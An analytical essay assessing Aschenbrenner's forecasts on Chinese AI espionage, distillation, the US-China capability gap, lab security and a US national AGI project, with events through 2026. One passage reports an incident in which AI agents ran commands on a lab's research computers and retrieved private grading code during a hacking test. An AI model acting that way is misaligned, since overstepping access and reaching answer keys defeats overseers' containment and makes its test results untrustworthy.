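Aschenbrenner thought stealing algorithmic secrets was China's most likely way to stay competitive. He estimated that better methods make training half an order of magnitude more efficient each year, so the same result takes about a third as much compute a year later. The gain is tenfold after two years and a hundredfold after four. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, so he considered those secrets equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more compute.

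Some secrets might matter more than any amount of compute. In 2024 Aschenbrenner believed that labs were about to run out of useful text to train on and needed a new approach, perhaps based on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A country without the new approach would get stuck however many chips it had.

Aschenbrenner was less worried about the theft of model weights in the short term. In the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that stealing GPT-4 would not do much for the CCP. He most feared the theft of a model able to do AI research itself, just before an intelligence explosion. China could run copies of that model and have them build its successor, even if China had been far behind until then.

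But the copies would need chips. With a twenty-fifth of the compute, China could run about a twenty-fifth as many automated researchers, and it would have to split its chips between them and their experiments. Aschenbrenner thought China might make up for this by building faster and taking fewer precautions. It could still take fewer precautions, but the shortage of memory makes a stolen model less useful than he supposed. The theft would still be a disaster for the American lead, since China would have gone from being years behind to at least having the same starting point.

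Some critics replied that China could not use stolen secrets because much of a lab's knowledge is tacit, meaning that its engineers learned it through practice and could not write it all down. Aschenbrenner answered that running a huge training job is delicate and does take tacit skill, but that Chinese labs already had that skill. He said a researcher could explain the other kind of knowledge, the recipe, which includes the model's architecture and how to scale it, in an hour-long call.

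The record since then mostly supports him on skill. Chinese labs have trained very large models well, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. But DeepSeek's trouble with Ascend chips suggests that some know-how is specific to particular hardware, so a recipe developed on Nvidia machines may not transfer easily to Huawei's. His answer also creates a problem for his own argument, because if Chinese researchers are good enough to use a secret after an hour's explanation, they are probably good enough to discover many such secrets themselves.

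### Did the breakthroughs leak?

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. He had one public case to cite, the arrest of Google software engineer Linwei Ding, which he called "probably just the tip of the iceberg".

Ding took thousands of pages of confidential information about the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that prosecutors said he began three years after joining Google in 2019, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said the thefts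 benefited the People's Republic of China. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. He upheld the trade-secret convictions, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*), and he is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese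 entities over trade secret theft*).

The case shows that one employee could take a great deal from a company that Aschenbrenner thought was perhaps the best protected AI lab. It does not confirm his forecast, because the theft came before he made it and the court did not find that Ding was working for Beijing. Ding also took documents about computing infrastructure, not a new way to build AGI or the weights of a finished model.

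A successful intelligence operation might never become public, so the lack of a proven leak is only weak evidence against one. Aschenbrenner quoted the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research. If that were true, Chinese labs would probably have known how to do whatever American labs could do, and only a lack of compute would have held them back. But from outside, this would look much the same as a China with talented researchers and too few chips. Chinese companies could also get secrets without theft, by hiring people who know them. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed job offers to nearly everyone named on the paper about Google's Gemini model.

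### The distillation dispute

The larger accusation now is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anyone who can use the stronger model can collect its answers without a break-in, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation in their terms of use. Distillation transfers some of the stronger model's abilities but not its weights, and it does not directly reveal how the developer trained that model.

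In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents from China, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Western labs do routinely distil their own models, but the American complaint is about using a competitor's model without permission.

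Reuters's sources disagree about how much distillation matters, and each side has reason to prefer its own account. One US official said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3. It credits its own changes to the architecture, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). In an earlier experiment, a model with one of these changes matched a standard model while using 20% less training compute. 佘 adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved further after American labs strengthened their defences against distillation. This is decent evidence that Moonshot doesn't depend entirely on new answers from American models, although it could have used answers collected earlier.

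### How far behind China is, and why

The best Chinese models are now only a few months behind the best closed models on sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of models whose weights anyone can download by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, although Amazon has far more computing power than Moonshot.

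Other measures give a somewhat larger gap. Epoch AI finds that open models have been an average of four months behind on its general index since January 2026. In October, its *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent Chinese models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

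Aschenbrenner expected a few American labs to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked. Leaks could explain why the gap is small, but so could open publication, independent work or distillation. The history of DeepSeek's R1 gives some idea of how much these other causes explain.

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 the following January, 130 days later by Raschka's count. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, one of the approaches that Aschenbrenner hoped American labs could keep secret. So a Chinese lab had one of the breakthroughs he considered key well within his 24 months.

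DeepSeek did not need to steal the method behind its reasoning model, R1. Research on reinforcement learning had been public for decades, and the release of o1-preview showed that the approach worked for language models. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users, which made it hard for other labs to train their models on that reasoning. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes R1 as the work of a lab that changed direction extremely quickly. DeepSeek then published its method and the model's weights, so other Chinese labs could build on them without stealing anything. Aschenbrenner had expected secrecy to widen the gap between open and closed models, but he did not account for Chinese labs publishing frontier methods themselves.

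Distillation probably matters more for recent models. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judges the model "somewhat distilled" and estimates its real lag at about six months, because it does better on benchmarks than in practice. He finds it closer to the frontier in post-training, when a model learns to reason and carry out tasks, than in pre-training, when it learns from enormous amounts of text. Distillation would produce this pattern, since a stronger model's answers are especially useful in post-training. A chip shortage would also produce it, since it hurts pre-training most.

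Published methods and capable researchers probably account for most of China's ability to keep up, and distillation for some of the speed. Undetected theft may have helped, but the gap can be explained without it. At the rate of algorithmic progress Aschenbrenner assumes, a lead of three to six months is equivalent to having 1.3 to 1.8 times as much compute. A lab that stole today's methods would therefore gain much less than the 10 to 100 times he expected, unless American companies are hiding a far larger lead.

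Comparisons of released models may understate how far China is behind. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and an intelligence explosion would probably begin with an unreleased model. Chinese labs could not distil that model, and its methods might still be secret. Theft would then be worth much more than it is now, even though China has caught up this far without any proven theft of a frontier model.

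## The case for secured labs and a US national project, and the objection that it feeds the race

Aschenbrenner drew two main recommendations from his forecast about China: American AI labs should protect their work well enough to keep out a determined state, and the US government should take charge of building superintelligence through what he called "the Project." Ordinary espionage was enough to justify basic security, but his case for security so strict that no company could provide it alone depended on the CCP waking up to AGI. The need for that level of security was one of his main reasons for expecting a government project.

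### Security that companies cannot provide

Aschenbrenner wanted labs to start by copying firms that already keep secrets well, such as quantitative trading firms, which hold on to their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. He guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough, so the lab could vet them and watch them closely.

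Aschenbrenner thought this would no longer be enough once AI became the top priority of Chinese intelligence. Labs would then need data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would need security clearances, work in the sealed rooms governments use for classified material, and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Each would know only part of the research. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would keep testing the defences by trying to break in.

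Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that only the government can vet people intensively enough, threaten them with prison for leaks and physically protect the data centres. He also cited an unnamed security expert, who estimated that even after an all-out private effort to protect an AGI's weights, China could probably steal them if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought getting the chance below 10% would more or less take a government project. This is one person's guess, but state hackers regularly steal data from companies as large as Microsoft.

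The strictest security measures conflict with how labs make money. A lab can't cut a model off from the internet while selling access to it online, so full isolation could protect only models that the lab uses internally. Isolation also doesn't prevent distillation, which means training another model on answers that the lab has sold.

Aschenbrenner answered the complaint that these measures would slow research by arguing that America would do better to work at 90% speed and keep its lead than to work at full speed and have everything stolen. Suppose an American lab makes ten units of progress a year, or nine with strict security. If China steals everything, the unsecured lab has no lead. But if Chinese labs can make eight units without theft, the secured lab leads by only one. If they weren't stealing anything to begin with, security has cut the American lead from two units to one. His argument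 therefore depends on theft accounting for much of Chinese progress, but published methods and capable researchers seem to account for more of it.

### How secure the labs are

For a fuller account of the measures, Aschenbrenner pointed to the think tank RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND's Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers that each should withstand:

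| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Aschenbrenner called for SL5 security by the time AGI arrives. In 2024 Google DeepMind rated itself 0 on its own similar scale, which went up to 4. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter standard for its strongest model, but that standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company. The labs publish little about their defences, and none is known to have reached SL5.

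An incident in July 2026 suggests that barriers inside the labs are also weak. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five of the company's AI agents ran commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code during a test of hacking skills. The agents started with more access than a foreign spy would have, so the incident is better evidence about containing AI than about keeping China out, though Aschenbrenner wanted strong security for both purposes.

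That is one reason security has support among people who reject his view of the race. Terrorists or North Korea could also use stolen weights, without any safeguards the developer had added. And an agreement to slow down would achieve little if anyone could steal the parties' models. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by the user gideonf, attacks nearly everything else in his programme but accepts better cyber-security and limits on the spread of weights. It argues that governments could arrange both through normal politics, without declaring a national emergency.

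Strict security would still make labs less open. Researchers who are not allowed to discuss their work with colleagues will miss errors and repeat experiments, and intensive vetting would probably drive away some of the many foreign scientists at American labs. Outsiders would also find it harder to check whether a model is safe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object to racing partly because secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

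### What the Project would be

Aschenbrenner expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined that frightening demonstrations of AI, and perhaps the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs, would persuade Washington to act as suddenly as it did at the start of the Covid pandemic. The labs would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

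Aschenbrenner didn't think a national project had to mean outright nationalisation. The labs, cloud companies and government might form a joint venture, with a relationship like the Defense Department's with Boeing. Allies would join, and the Senate might confirm the main officials. He presented the project mostly as a prediction, and wrote that it was inevitable but might not be good.

Aschenbrenner also had a reason for a national project that did not depend on China. He thought a company in control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and he trusted the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders more than a company's chief executive. However, he warned that a dictator with robot soldiers would no longer have to fear a coup. Robot soldiers would similarly weaken the American safeguard of generals refusing illegal orders.

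### Why a lead matters for safety

The most original part of his case is that a large lead makes AI safer. He thought developers might need to stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure they could control their systems, or move much of their compute from making models stronger to making them safe. A country two years ahead would have time to do this, but one only two months ahead would rush through the most dangerous period for fear that its rival would finish first.

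Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that feared AGI would also see that falling months behind could be permanent, so each would be tempted to cheat. He contrasted this with the nuclear arms reductions of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with so many thousands of weapons that secretly building a few more would have gained little. A country that cheated on an AI treaty might gain everything. He expected a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the benefits of superintelligence, and China would give up its own superintelligence project.

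By this standard the United States is already in trouble, because the best Chinese models trail by only about three to six months. A six-month stop would use up the lead, unless American labs have much stronger unreleased models.

Even a large lead might not bring the promised caution. gideonf argues that a security establishment that has built the Project to win a race will find it hard to stop racing and use its lead for safety. The United States finished the atomic bomb even after the German programme had failed, and in the late 1950s it feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. The objection is a good one because the people able to slow the Project would also be responsible for keeping it ahead.

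Rendall and colleagues point out that the deal would require China to watch the United States approach superintelligence without attacking first. They also doubt that Washington would use its lead for safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. Aschenbrenner recognized the danger of an attack, and hoped that an early offer would prevent "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. But the offer would have to come after China knew it had lost and before it became desperate, and a fast intelligence explosion might leave only weeks to make it.

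### From the essays to Washington

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The consultancy Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years before Aschenbrenner brought the idea to a wider audience.

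One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the Commission's 793-page report for evidence. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending an American programme, and none supported Helberg's claim. He also found basic mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

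A reader objected that China could have adopted a secret policy, and that Lovely's own evidence of Chinese aims included a plan from 2017. Lovely replied that the Commission's failure to find evidence of such a policy was fairly convincing evidence against one. That is too strong, since the report gives little sign that the Commission looked. But his search does show that the Commission recommended a race without making a case that China was in one.

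Gladstone put more weight on security. It called all the frontier labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", which is close to what Aschenbrenner feared, though no public case has confirmed the claim.

By December 2026 the US government had not created the Project. Congress had not funded a crash programme for AGI, and the leading labs were still private competitors. The closest equivalent was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with an order that compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But its purpose is to apply AI to scientific research, not to merge the labs or build superintelligence.

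The US government's talk of an AI race has been more consistent than its policy. Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration has promised to remove regulations that get in the way. But in December 2025 he announced that he would approve exports of Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips to China. Former national security adviser Jake Sullivan called the decision "nuts", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*. Rendall and colleagues see such exports as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. In November 2026 the government tightened its chip restrictions again, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

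### Could an American race start a Chinese one?

The main objection to the Project is that it could cause the race the United States is trying to win. There is evidence that China has not gone all-out. If Washington now announced that superintelligence will decide who rules the world, and that it intends to get there first, Chinese leaders who doubted that AGI was near would learn that the American government believes in it. They would also have a new reason to be afraid, because Aschenbrenner says the winner could probably disarm a nuclear power. If they responded with the effort he predicted, the American lead would shrink and both sides would have less time for safety.

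The commentator Richard Hanania made an early version of this argument in 2024. He thinks governments often copy their peers instead of working out what would serve them best, and that China has taken many of its ideas from the West, from communism to the fears of overpopulation behind the one-child policy. His main example is genetic engineering. A government focused on gaining power might have embraced it, but China imprisoned He Jiankui, the scientist who made the first gene-edited babies, after Western ethicists protested. Hanania concludes that China could ignore AGI too, unless American officials start treating it as a matter of national survival.

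Aschenbrenner admitted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that his essays might alert China, but said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read them. Hanania replied that Xi didn't need to read them, because Beijing would notice if they changed American policy.

Aschenbrenner has a better answer in the essays, where he expects the same leaps in AI to wake up both governments whatever either of them says. If he is right, American restraint can only delay a Chinese effort. But delay would still be valuable, because he thinks the difference between a two-month and a two-year lead could decide whether humanity controls superintelligence. If declaring the Project brought the Chinese effort forward by a year, the US could lose up to a year of its lead. The Project would have to add more than that to the lead by speeding up American research and stopping theft.

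China has not started an all-out effort in the two years since the Commission's recommendation, which counts somewhat against both sides. If Aschenbrenner is right, the enormous improvement in AI should have prompted one, and if the strongest form of the objection is right, so should American politicians' constant talk of a race. But talk is a weak test of the objection, because a merged American lab with trillions of dollars and a military purpose would be far more alarming, especially as Chinese military researchers already worry that American AI could find their nuclear missiles.

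The objection mostly doesn't apply to security work that labs do quietly, as Hanania recommends. Every technology company tries to protect its secrets, so Beijing would learn very little from background checks and tighter access to code. The later measures would be harder to hide. If the NSA moved into the labs and soldiers guarded the data centres, China could reasonably conclude that the Project had begun.

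### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further and argue that the case for racing is self-defeating. They accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, then ask what a sensible rival would do.

The rival would have good reason to attack before the leader built superintelligence, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. It might not attack if it did not grasp what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The leader could work in secret, but the data centres are too big to hide. The rival might also hold off if it believed it could still win, but that requires a close race, which neither side is guaranteed to win.

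The leader would also have to control the system. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI gives a decisive advantage only if it improves too quickly for others to catch up, and that control is hardest when improvement is that quick. Even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people overwhelming power over their own country.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate this with a game. Each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Let *q* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so a government should hold back if *q* is greater than one in nine.

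Whether a government should race depends on the scores. If winning alone were worth 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did, and the game would be the prisoner's dilemma that Aschenbrenner has in mind. If winning alone stayed at 2 but being left behind scored −20, a government would have to be about 72% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons for scoring a lone victory low, since the winner might start a war or lose control of its own system. Their score for the loser is less convincing, because they also describe being at an enemy's mercy as the worst outcome a state can imagine.

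This makes verification essential. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about it because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now that the strongest models are general-purpose commercial products. Chinese labs have also stayed close to the frontier with far fewer chips, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient methods would make a secret project harder to spot.

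### Talks and slowdowns in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits that autumn. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that after they met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". They made no binding agreement but agreed to discuss a way to notify each other of AI incidents. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" and that Trump said he would not change American regulation of advanced AI.

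Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, BigGo Finance reports. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence, but not about exactly what it meant. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this would work.

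The summits show that the two governments can discuss superintelligence while neither has a decisive lead. But they don't refute Aschenbrenner, who doubted that rivals would limit their own progress toward superintelligence. Either country can keep humans involved in military decisions and report accidents without training a weaker model. A better test of his view would be a limit on training that each side could check, and the two governments have not announced one.

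One US supporter of slowing down is Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who in 2024 wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He called for a slowdown in September 2026, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he outlined a law for frontier labs. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

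Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed his September call. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Trump adviser David Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning the big labs would use the rules for their own benefit.

Amodei's waiting period is much shorter than the six-month stop Aschenbrenner had in mind, but a single 90-day wait that China did not match could still use up half or more of the present lead. The wait would matter less if American labs are further ahead than is publicly known, or if Chinese labs depend on American releases and so have to wait too. Precautions that slow American labs less are easier to defend. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they would hurt or help.
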